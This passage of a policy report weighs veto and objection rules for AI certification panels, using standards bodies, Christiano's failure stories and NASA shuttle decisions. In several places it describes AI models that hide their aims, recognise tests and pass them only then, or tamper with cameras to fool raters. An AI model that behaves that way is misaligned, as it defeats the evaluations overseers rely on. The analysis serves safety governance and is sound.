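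| Evidence of the failure | A record of the model doing in ordinary use what it avoided in the tests |

She could write the first in a minute and the second in an afternoon. The third requires access to the model's inner workings, and the fourth may be impossible before release, because ordinary use has not begun. The leaked draft law that Anthropic promoted would also require a government that wanted to halt a model to name a failure scenario.

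### What the requirement gains and what it costs

Requiring objectors to name a failure scenario or a test will often stop people who object out of general unease or for private motives, but it will also stop some people with sound doubts. Suppose that in the seven-reviewer example the requirement stops 80% of mistaken objections and 40% of correct ones. (Both figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.) Each reviewer's chance of objecting then falls from 10% to 2% for a safe system, and from 70% to 42% for an unsafe one. If one objection is still enough to block, the chance of refusing a safe system falls from 52% to 13% (1 − 0.98⁷), and the chance of approving an unsafe one rises about a hundredfold, from 0.02% to 2.2% (0.58⁷).

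If half of the systems are unsafe, that trade is worthwhile only when a false approval is less than about 18 times as bad as a false refusal. Even then, a 6-of-7 rule that doesn't require reasons is more attractive, because it refuses 15% of safe systems, nearly as few as the requirement does, and certifies only 0.4% of unsafe ones. The requirement would match the 6-of-7 rule only if it blocked no more than about a fifth of correct objections.

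The requirement does badly here partly because it discards unexplained objections, which are still evidence that a system is unsafe. With these figures, a reviewer makes a reasoned objection to 42% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones, so a reasoned objection divides the odds that a system is safe by 21. She makes an unexplained objection to 28% of unsafe systems and 8% of safe ones, which divides the odds by 3.5. A panel could use both kinds by blocking a system after one reasoned objection or two unexplained ones.

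| What blocks certification | Unsafe systems certified | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objection | 0.02% | 52% |
| One reasoned objection | 2.2% | 13% |
| One reasoned objection or two unexplained ones | 0.16% | 22% |
| Any two objections (six of seven) | 0.4% | 15% |

If a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, the third rule is the best way to use these votes when a false approval is between about 35 and 208 times as bad as a false refusal.

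These figures also assume that when one reviewer cannot explain her doubt, her colleagues might still be able to explain theirs. Suppose instead that nobody can put the danger into words in 40% of unsafe systems, and that in the rest, every reviewer who notices the danger can describe it. The requirement still stops 40% of correct objections, but a panel that accepts only reasoned ones now certifies 40% of unsafe systems instead of 2.2%. The third rule in the table still certifies 0.16%, because two reviewers can block a system without explaining anything. A strict reasoned veto is therefore dangerous if some hazards are hard for anyone to explain, though it is tolerable if some reviewers are just bad at explaining themselves.

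### How standards bodies handle objections

ASTM, an American organisation that publishes technical standards for materials and products, has detailed rules for objections that come with a written reason. A draft standard goes through these steps:

1. A subcommittee votes on the draft. At least 60% of its voting members must return a ballot, and two-thirds of the votes for or against must be in favour.
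2. Anyone who votes against the draft must attach a written statement.
3. The subcommittee considers each statement. If the objector doesn't withdraw it, members can find it "not persuasive" or unrelated to the draft, but they must record their reasons and need a two-thirds majority.
4. If a motion to find it not persuasive fails, or if nobody proposes to dismiss the objection, the draft comes off the ballot.
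5. If the draft survives, it goes to the main committee, where it needs 90% of the votes. New objections raised there return to the subcommittee, and both bodies must vote by two-thirds to set them aside.

An objector who loses at meetings of both bodies can demand a further ballot of the subcommittee, and the objection succeeds if that ballot falls short of two-thirds. ASTM's Committee on Standards then checks every dismissal. Training slides from ASTM (2025) describe it as a nine-member group that hears procedural but not technical appeals. A chair can also recommend that members not reconsider an objection whose reasons they have already rejected, so a member could not stall a draft by making the same argument 102 times, as the United States has done with appointments at the World Trade Organization.

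On a panel of seven where everyone votes, setting aside an objection would take five votes, so the objector needs two allies. Counting votes alone, this is a 5-of-7 rule, which certifies 2.9% of unsafe systems in the example and refuses 2.6% of safe ones. But ASTM members vote after reading the objector's reason. Suppose that each reviewer who missed a real danger has a 50% chance of recognizing it once a colleague describes it, and that a mistaken objection persuades one in ten of the others. The panel would then certify 0.14% of unsafe systems and refuse 12% of safe ones, which is better on both counts than a 6-of-7 rule without reasons. Here the written reason works by changing other people's votes, so if colleagues vote the objection down without reading it, the error rates are those of the 5-of-7 rule.

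An ASTM objector usually disputes the wording of a document, which makes it easier to be precise. In a column of advice for ASTM members, Enright tells objectors to cite the exact sentence, state each concern separately and suggest an alternative. The statement has to be complete, because the subcommittee need only act on what it contains. Under such a rule, a reviewer with a well-founded doubt could lose by explaining it poorly. AAMI, which develops standards for medical devices, asks for more. Its rules for voting on international standards require a member who votes no on a technical matter to give reasons, which "should include specific wording or actions which would resolve the objection". For an AI system, the equivalent would be a test or safeguard that would satisfy the objector.

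The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, settles objections by examining them rather than by voting. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the group has no formal members, so nobody could work out who was entitled to vote. The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group must examine each objection, and may then change the proposal, persuade the objector, or conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. If it decides not to fix the flaw, the chair can declare "rough consensus" despite the objection, provided that the group has properly considered the point and someone has explained the decision to the objector. The objector can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground.

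Resnick illustrates this with a protocol that a hundred people support. A few participants warn that it will congest the network and has no back-off mechanism. Nobody answers the objection, so there is no consensus despite the hundred supporters. In his opposite example, an engineer whose preferred algorithm lost the argument recruits a hundred colleagues to post messages in its favour. The chair asks each of them for new information and receives none, so the original decision stands.

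Resnick also writes that an IETF group must still deal with a substantive issue if the person who raised it disappears, and that an objector who gives up from exhaustion has not agreed. He rejects deals in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal. A certification panel could easily adopt the same practice. If an engineer wrote that nobody had tested the sandbox against the newest model and the company then fired the engineer, somebody would still have to answer the point before the panel could certify the model. OpenAI's dissent report, which the training team must answer, could work the same way.

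The drawback is that the IETF relies heavily on the chair to decide whether a group has answered an objection or just shouted it down. Resnick admits that chairs often treat a show of support as a vote and that minority concerns get lost.

### One plausible story is enough

Some alignment researchers apply a much harsher standard, rejecting a method if there is even one plausible story in which it fails. Paul Christiano described his version in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants a training method that would prevent an AI from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. He thinks of a method, tries to come up with a plausible story in which it fails, and repairs or replaces the method if he finds one. The story can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

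In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what cameras would show after each of its possible plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan that looks best to them. In his failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see, and uses that influence to tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks better than any real outcome would. He thinks this is likely eventually but far from certain, and that is enough for him to rule the method out.

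Christiano checks a failure story by adding detail. For example, the AI might fool people by changing configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and by sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Sometimes the added detail shows that the story can't work. He once imagined an AI that predicted everything by simulating the world in terms of atoms, then realised that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. A more modest version, in which the AI's picture of the world was unfamiliar to people, held up. A panel that required failure scenarios could do the same, accepting a brief scenario at first and dropping it only if the details contradicted something known.

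The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, turned the method into a contest in early 2022. Entrants had to propose a way to make an AI report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample the centre had published, so defeating it would require a new one. The centre received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Most of the entries used approaches it had already considered.

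A public list of this kind would save a certification panel much argument. Developers would know which failures to rule out before applying, and an objector could point to an unanswered item on the list without inventing a scenario. But a panel could not use Christiano's standard unchanged. A researcher who wrongly rejects a method can try another, whereas a panel that refused every system with a conceivable failure would never approve one. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. A panel also has to consider how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, which his method deliberately sets aside.

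### Attacking the argument instead of predicting a disaster

An objector can be specific without describing a catastrophe. Safety engineers call any doubt that would weaken a safety case a "defeater". They distinguish doubts about the conclusion ("the model did leak data last week"), about a piece of evidence ("the team ran that test on an older version"), and about the step from evidence to conclusion ("a model that recognised the test would also have passed it"). Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and the computer scientist John Rushby recommend that developers record every defeater and then refute it, change the safety case, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt.

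A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but a rule that accepts only failure scenarios moves it to the objector, much as happened to the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. If nobody can describe how the system might fail, it passes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for already relying on this kind of reasoning. In their account, AI researchers present a system as safe because the developer can't find problems with it at release, while an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its writers wanted to do. If the rule also accepts objections to the evidence or the reasoning, the developer keeps the burden of proof, and the objector still has to say something that the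 developer can answer.

Objections of this kind are easier to make if the developer has to write down its assumptions. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulation should require this for AI evaluations. Their examples of assumptions are that the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, that success or failure on a test task predicts the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The reviewer who thinks the model recognised the tests could object to the second assumption without predicting what the model would do next.

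Apollo Research also starts from claims. Specific evidence, such as a training task that rewarded a model for subverting its developers, could disprove one of the four claims its team at OpenAI is checking. Apollo has also proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine earlier versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. It argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its own aims. If each claim were a condition of certification, a reviewer could veto by naming the claim that had failed or that nobody had managed to check.

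### A simulation of vetoes that someone has to confirm

Hardly anyone has tested reasoned vetoes directly. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, November 2026) reports one relevant simulation. It considers organisations that all apply the same published rule, such as the maximum voltage for a transistor on a spacecraft, while each holds private test records suggesting that the rule is wrong for some of its own parts. In a small trial with invented data, three parties voted on proposed corrections.

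Every voting rule he tried went wrong. Under a two-of-three majority, two parties passed a change that harmed only the third, and two parties with opposite corrections took turns passing theirs, so the rule they were voting on kept flipping. Under unanimity, when some records contained errors, a mistaken party blocked a correct change in 32 of 200 random cases. Unanimity also let through a bad change that fell where one party had no records. When parties could veto based on their private records, one party made nine proposals, watched the votes, and estimated another's secret limit as 37, when it was 38.

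O'Hare then let a veto stand only if an independent test house measured the disputed cases again. This resolved the conflicts, and the parties had to disclose between one and 13 records. He points out that it was guaranteed to work because the simulation gave the test house the true answers. His final design drops voting and has a neutral body check each change, partly against reference data that no party chose. He concedes that no such data exist yet for any application he knows of.

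The trial is weak evidence about AI safety panels, because the data were synthetic and the parties were protecting trade secrets about hardware. It does show that a veto that needs confirmation depends on someone being able to find out whether the objection is true. A testing lab could find out whether a sandbox holds against a known attack, but no lab can yet establish whether a model that behaves well would keep doing so if it had the chance to take control.

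### Dangers that nobody can describe yet

Requiring objectors to name a failure scenario or a test may filter out the objections that matter most. In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, distinguished "legible" safety problems from "illegible" ones. Company leaders and officials understand legible problems and are unlikely to release a system until those are solved, but they may release one with illegible problems, which are obscure or hard to grasp. He concluded that solving legible problems may do little good, or even harm, because it mainly brings the release forward.

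A strict reasoned veto would strengthen this effect, because only reviewers who could describe the problem that worried them would have a veto. The effect would also grow with time, because as developers fix the failures that reviewers can describe, a larger share of the remaining unsafe systems will have failures that reviewers can't describe. The requirement might block 40% of correct objections this year and most of them a few years later, even if the rule stayed the same.

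Defenders of the requirement can answer that a reviewer who cannot describe the danger can still attack the developer's argument, for example by writing that the developer has not shown that its list of threats is complete. This is a fair point, but Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions behind their evaluations, including complete threat modelling. If they are right, a reviewer could raise the same objection to every advanced system, and the panel would again have a member whom no evidence could satisfy. Someone has to decide whether that objection is a good reason to stop or an objection to AI as such, and people's answers will depend on how much risk they think each new system adds.

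Requiring a failure scenario may also be a poor filter for bad objections. Writing a detailed, plausible one used to take skill and effort, but a competitor's nominee can now have a language model write several in minutes. The rule is then most likely to silence an honest reviewer who has only a vague unease. A test, or the exact claim in the safety case that the objector thinks is wrong, is harder to fake because colleagues can check whether it applies to the system under review.

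### Tests that the model may recognise

A test settles an objection only if a dangerous model would fail it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. She names a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one fails nine times out of ten. A pass should reduce her estimate to 2.4%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test half of the time and pass whenever it did, a pass should reduce her estimate only to 12%. A rule that treated her objection as settled would then certify the model despite that remaining risk.

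This problem made the Opus 4.5 results that Leike discussed look better than they should have, and in 2026 it also undermined an outside evaluation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, described preliminary tests by Apollo. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results could reveal little without much further work, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. If an objector had named Apollo's tests as the ones that would change her mind, the absence of misbehaviour should not have changed it.

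An objector who names a test can protect herself by also naming a check on it. She might ask the developer to show first that the test catches a model deliberately trained to misbehave, or to repeat the test while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo's training-run assessments offer another way around the problem, because a model's behavior during a test doesn't change the record of what it was rewarded for in training.

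Naming a test in advance also helps a developer pass without fixing the problem, because it can train the model on tasks like those in the test until the score improves. O'Hare's parties similarly learned one another's limits by submitting proposals and watching the response, so he would give each party a fixed number of submissions and never reveal which items it had failed. A panel could do much the same if the objector publicly described the kind of test and an outside evaluator kept the questions secret. The developer would then have to trust the evaluator without seeing the questions, and might reasonably refuse if it feared an unfair test.

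### Who decides whether an objection is specific enough

Someone must rule on whether an objector's reason is good enough, and that person may end up with more power than the reviewers. ASTM gives the decision to a two-thirds majority of the objector's peers, and the IETF gives it to a chair. In a company, the chief executive might appoint the person who decides. Suppose that this person, like any reviewer in the example, fails to spot the danger in 30% of unsafe systems, and dismisses every objection to a system he thinks is safe. The panel would then certify at least 30% of unsafe systems, even though seven other people had a veto.

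A panel can reduce this power by having the person who admits objections check only their form, meaning whether the reviewer has identified a claim, a test or a scenario and has said what would change her mind. Other people would then decide whether she was right. ASTM has a similar division, since the members judge whether an objection is persuasive and the Committee on Standards checks only that they followed the procedure. More empty objections would get through, because an objection can meet the formal requirements without having any merit. But for a company deciding on a system it might not be able to withdraw, admitting an empty objection is probably a better mistake than rejecting a correct one. A technical assistant could also help the reviewer turn a doubt into a claim that others can check, which would save some of the correct objections that the requirement would otherwise stop.

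### Tests that take years

A team can probably check a sandbox against a new model within days. But if a reviewer doubts that a model will keep behaving well through a year of continuous work, the test would take about a year. If she doubts that it would behave well given a real opportunity to seize power, nobody can safely run the test. Christiano's standard is slow too, since he expected confidence in a training method to come from convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing" to find a plausible failure story.

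The rule must therefore specify what happens to an objection while the test is pending. If the objection stands until somebody completes the test, a reviewer who wants to stop all AI development can name a ten-year test and still meet every formal requirement. If it lapses after six months, the developer can get past it by waiting. ASTM faces an equivalent problem when it renews standards, and its default is withdrawal. A standard lapses after eight years without a new approval, and if objections to renewing it are still open by then, the committee must resolve them or withdraw the standard.

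A certification panel could use the time better by approving a smaller step, such as release to a few hundred customers whose use the company monitors, which would also produce some of the missing evidence. Any deadline would have to depend on who was causing the delay. When SecureBio evaluated GPT-6 Astra, it got four of the five days it had agreed with OpenAI. If an objection expired on a fixed date, a developer could defeat it by being slow to grant access, so the deadline should count only the time when the objector has the model and the computing power her test needs.

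## What happened when NASA's engineers objected to a flight?

Official records describe three occasions when engineers raised a danger to the space shuttle and NASA's managers went ahead anyway. In 1986 engineers named the part that might fail, in 2003 they asked for pictures that could have revealed damage, and in 2006 two senior officials voted against a flight that ended safely. None of the objectors had a final veto, so the cases give some idea of what a veto would have changed.

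### Challenger, 1986

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

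Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned about those seals the evening before. On a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, Roger Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring is harder and takes longer to close the gap. Each joint had a backup ring, but tests suggested it was reliable only for the first 170 thousandths of a second after ignition. If the cold delayed the first ring beyond that, neither might seal. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol advised against launching below that.

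Boisjoly's evidence came from inspecting used boosters. On the 53°F flight, gas had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease around almost a third of one joint. But someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left far more soot. When asked to quantify his concern, he said that he couldn't and that he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back.

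George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had a veto in practice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, complained that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might delay the flight until April.

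Thiokol's staff left the call for a planned five minutes but took thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launch. They reasoned that a ring could erode three times as much as the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would be in position if the first failed. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

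Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening the roles had switched, he said, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had held. A claim that the cold would make them all fail would have been false, so even a correct warning could not have met that standard of proof.

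The officials who made the final decision never heard the warning. Late that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings because he thought the matter had been settled at his level. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

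In July 1985, after an O-ring had failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a "launch constraint", a formal block on later flights. But Mulloy had the power to waive it, and he did so six times in a row before Challenger's last flight without Aldrich or Moore knowing.

A second contractor had doubts that morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter (the winged craft carrying the crew), worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the heat-resistant tiles. One of its vice-presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Rockwell's division president said he had meant this as a recommendation not to launch. Aldrich heard only a reservation, and the commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous. Since Rockwell neither approved nor clearly objected, a unanimity rule would have delayed the launch, but an individual veto rule would not have. The ice played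 no part in the accident, but waiting for it to melt would have let the O-rings warm up and might have saved the crew.

### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA (2011) estimates that the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and hit at more than 400 miles per hour. The foam made a hole in the wing's heat protection. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure, and all seven astronauts died.

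Cameras had recorded foam striking Columbia's wing, and the engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. National security agencies might have been able to take them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA and contractor staff started three requests for pictures. One team sent its request through an engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers thought the engineers would like the pictures but the flight didn't need them. The managers asked who wanted the pictures and whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement" for them, but did not assess the merits of the request. An expert they trusted had also told them, without doing any analysis, that foam would not be a problem. The managers did not mean their decision against seeking pictures as a final answer to the engineers, but the engineers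 never realised this. The board's account, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

The board found that managers had required engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when someone should have had to show that it was safe. The pictures would have been the best evidence, but the engineers needed proof of danger to get them.

The engineers' analysis was also weak. Their computer model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but they judged that the damage would stop short of the tiles' dense inner layer. They were using the model far outside the range of its test data. Their briefings to managers did not discuss damage to the panels on the wing's front edge, where the hole was, and no manager asked about it. The safety representatives at the meetings were passive, so they probably would not have used a veto.

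There was also little to veto, because Columbia was already in orbit and had to come down within about a month. The engineers' problem was that they could not order a test. In a study for the board, NASA concluded that if managers had known by the seventh day of the flight that the damage could be catastrophic, crews working around the clock could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia would have run out of the chemical that cleaned its air. The board called a rescue challenging but feasible, provided that nothing went wrong in preparing or launching Atlantis.

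### Discovery, 2006

In July 2005, the first shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster shed about a pound of foam, and engineers removed the section of foam it came from. The ice/frost ramps, pieces of foam covering 37 brackets along the fuel tank, remained. Managers met in June 2006 to decide whether Discovery could fly on a mission called STS-121. According to the transcript of NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), everyone on the review board voted "go" except Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable.

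The objectors worried that cracks beneath the thick foam could free larger pieces than the ramps had shed so far. Engineers thought no piece would weigh more than a fifth of a pound, but Spaceflight Now reported that they could not prove it. O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's manager, recommended flying but put the ramps at the top of the risk chart, because he thought the risk was too great for him to accept alone.

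NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, gave several reasons for overruling the two men. The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had caused neither of its two losses. A hurried redesign might be worse, and one new version had already lost a large chunk in a wind tunnel, where the old design shed little. If foam damaged Discovery, its crew could shelter on the International Space Station, which had supplies for about 82 days, while NASA took six or seven weeks to prepare Atlantis to rescue them. The government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and Griffin feared that a delay would lead to a rush of flights at the end. He said he was accepting a risk to the vehicle and the programme, but not to the crew.

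The possibility of rescue also explains why O'Connor and Scolese did not press further. In a joint statement (NASA, 2006), they said that the ramps needed redesigning but did not threaten the crew's safe return. Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (2006) reports that both men handwrote on the flight's readiness certificate that they did not oppose Griffin's decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor also voted as he did to make sure that the decision went up to Griffin.

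A journalist asked how officials could recommend "no-go" and still be content to fly. Griffin answered that the board had not been unanimous, so somebody had to decide. He said that if NASA flew only when everyone wanted to go, it would not need an administrator, because the rule would be "We just make sure that no one is unhappy." He regarded the views of the chief engineer and the safety chief as advice, though he insisted that they had an obligation to give it.

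Discovery lifted off on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing is very weak evidence about who was right. According to Harwood's *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (2006), the engineers who rated a disaster "probable" meant over the 17 flights the shuttle had left, not on this flight in particular. If "probable" means a 50% chance over 17 flights, the risk on each flight is about 4%, so this flight had a 96% chance of returning safely even if those engineers were right. Someone who thought a 4% risk and a 0.1% risk equally likely before the launch should have lowered their probability for the 4% risk only from 50% to 49% after the landing.

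Griffin's 114 flights are better evidence. If the risk was 4% per flight, the shuttle had only about a 1% chance of flying that many times without losing a vehicle to the ramps. But if the risk was 1%, the chance of a clean record was 32%, and the chance of a loss in the next 17 flights was still about one in six. These figures assume that the risk was the same on every flight. A clean record had misled NASA twice before. Mulloy cited 24 successful flights the night before Challenger's launch, and the shuttle had flown 112 times without losing a vehicle to foam before Columbia's last flight. Foam destroyed no more shuttles on later flights, but that doesn't settle the argument, because NASA was already working on replacement ramps.

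### Who can block a flight under NASA's rules

The Columbia board called for an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle programme's requirements and any waivers of them. NASA (2013) traces two later reforms, its technical authorities and its protection of dissenting opinions, to the board's report.

Technical authorities are officials responsible for engineering, safety or the crew's health. Their power comes from the administrator, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* specifies that their funding must be independent of the programmes they check. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* adds that their directions about the requirements they set are binding. A programme manager who disagrees can ask more senior officials for a review. Under this arrangement, a manager in Mulloy's position could not waive a technical authority's requirement alone.

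Other people can dissent but not block. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* sets three conditions for a formal dissent:

- the disagreement has a sound rationale and is not just unyielding opposition;
- the individual judges it important enough for higher management to review and decide;
- the individual asks for it to be recorded and resolved through the process.

A dissent rises one level at a time, to the administrator if necessary. NASA has called it a "Formal Dissent" since 2020, and NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) states that an objector may take a disagreement that far without retribution or suppression.

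Neither procedure gives anyone a final veto, because the administrator can overrule both a technical authority and a dissenter. A technical authority can veto some decisions, and only more senior officials can lift that veto, while a dissenter can make those officials consider an objection. The 2006 decision would probably have been the same under these rules, since Griffin already knew the objections and the reasons for them.

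Formal dissent procedures could have changed the decision to launch Challenger in 1986, because the main failure was that the engineers' objection never reached the officials with the final say. But somebody would have had to file a dissent late at night, against their own managers. Boisjoly opposed the launch as strongly as anyone, yet he testified that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer, and he said nothing more when the call resumed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers after the call. They told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

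### What a veto would have changed

| Objection | What the objectors offered | Likely effect of a veto | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | A failure scenario and some evidence | No launch in the cold | The seals failed |
| Rockwell, 1986 | An unknown hazard | Unclear, as Rockwell never plainly said no | The ice did no harm |
| Columbia's engineers, 2003 | A request for a test | None, with the shuttle already in orbit | The wing failed |
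| O'Connor and Scolese, 2006 | A failure scenario | No launch until a redesign, if they had used it | A safe return |

Boisjoly's objection and O'Connor and Scolese's would both have met a requirement to name a failure scenario, so a veto rule with that requirement would have stopped both the fatal launch and the safe one. The requirement doesn't separate a correct warning from one that may have been mistaken. But if the rule had required evidence of the failure itself, neither objection would have counted, and Challenger would still have flown.

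Whether a veto would have stopped the 1986 launch also depends on who held it. Thiokol could already have stopped the launch, because Hardy would not overrule it, but its managers gave way. Lund, the obvious person to hold an engineering veto, changed his recommendation within half an hour. Boisjoly or Thompson would probably have used a veto, but few organisations would give one to an engineer at their level. To protect itself against this kind of pressure, a company would have to give the veto to someone whose employer doesn't need the customer's approval.

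If O'Connor and Scolese had held vetoes in 2006, they might have voted differently. O'Connor could vote "no-go" knowing that Griffin would decide. If his vote alone had grounded the shuttle, he would have had to weigh the delay himself, along with the later rush of flights that Griffin feared. O'Connor and Scolese had already written that they could accept the flight. With vetoes, they might have voted "go" with conditions, in which case the flight, which was safe, might still have gone ahead, but Griffin would have received a less candid account of their opinion.

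The delay at stake was also much shorter in 1986 than in 2006. Thiokol first suggested waiting only until the afternoon, and even Mulloy's worst case was a launch in April. O'Connor and Scolese wanted a redesign that would not reach the fuel tanks until the autumn at the earliest. A panel that treated the two objections alike because both included a failure scenario would have ignored this difference.

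OpenAI's procedure for training runs avoids one of the mistakes of 1986, because the leaders who can veto a run consider a written dissent report, whereas Aldrich and Moore never heard the engineers' objections. But a leader could repeat another mistake by asking the report's author how likely the failure is and approving the run because the author can't give a figure. That would shift the burden of proof to the dissenter, as the managers did on the Thiokol call.

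### Limits of the three cases

These cases are famous because two ended in disaster and the third was a public test of whether NASA had changed, so we can't tell from them how often objectors are right. The shuttle flew 135 times, and this report has no count of the objections that managers overruled before safe flights or the objections that stopped a flight. At the 2006 briefing, Hale remembered at least one earlier "no-go" recommendation. If engineers had objected just as seriously before 40 flights that landed safely, Challenger would be one correct warning in 41, and a veto would have looked much harder to justify.

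Hindsight also affects the testimony. Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had known of Thiokol's advice, but he said so after seven people had died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that each decision to keep launching made sense at the time to the people who made it. She traces the two accidents partly to NASA's gradual acceptance of damage it had once considered abnormal. Both engineers and managers took part in this, so a veto at the last meeting might have come too late to change what most of them believed. The Columbia board similarly traced the accident to the foam and to NASA's history, budget and culture, which a voting rule would not have changed.

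The three decisions also come from one organisation and concern one vehicle. Engineers could recover and inspect its boosters after each flight, so Boisjoly could show his managers soot from an earlier flight. A reviewer who suspects an AI model of hiding its aims may have no comparable evidence, which makes a demand for proof even harder to meet.

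## Which rules lie between one person's veto and a majority vote?

In 2006, Bryan O'Connor voted "no-go", which recorded his objection without blocking the flight. A certification panel can give each member both that option and a veto. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) compares a rule of this kind with ordinary unanimity, under which each member can only consent or block.

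### Majority voting with a veto

One alternative lets each member vote for a proposal, vote against it or veto it. The proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and at least k members vote for it.

Members in the model either share a goal or have a private reason to keep things as they are. Each receives possibly misleading evidence about whether the proposal is good. A member with a private reason vetoes under either rule, so the rules give different results only when everyone shares the goal. Under unanimity, a member with weak evidence against the proposal cannot report it without blocking the proposal, so she sometimes approves against her own judgement, as in the jury models. The third option lets her vote against the proposal without vetoing it, so the vote count decides the result.

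Suppose that three members share a goal, that each one's evidence is right two-thirds of the time, and that the proposal is as likely to be good as bad. With the third option, they all vote as their evidence points and reach the correct answer 74% of the time, which is the best that three such pieces of evidence allow. Under unanimity, they reach it only 65% of the time. (Bouton and colleagues give 88% for unanimity, which seems to be the ratio of these two figures.)

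The third option helps more in the earlier example of seven reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, where strategic voting made unanimity worse than a 5-of-7 rule on both kinds of error. If five approvals are enough and everyone keeps a veto, doubters can vote against certification without using their vetoes, and the panel does as well as it would under the 5-of-7 rule. A reviewer who has watched the model break out of its sandbox can still block certification alone.

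Bouton and colleagues prove that majority voting with a veto is at least as good for every member as unanimity. It is better unless a single piece of negative evidence outweighs positive evidence from everyone else, in which case members veto under both rules. The proof assumes that members have independent evidence, are equally cautious and don't talk before voting. When members differ in caution, the veto option still did better in a computer search of three-member groups, and provably does better in sufficiently large groups. But Coughlan found that unanimity does just as well if equally cautious members can talk freely before voting.

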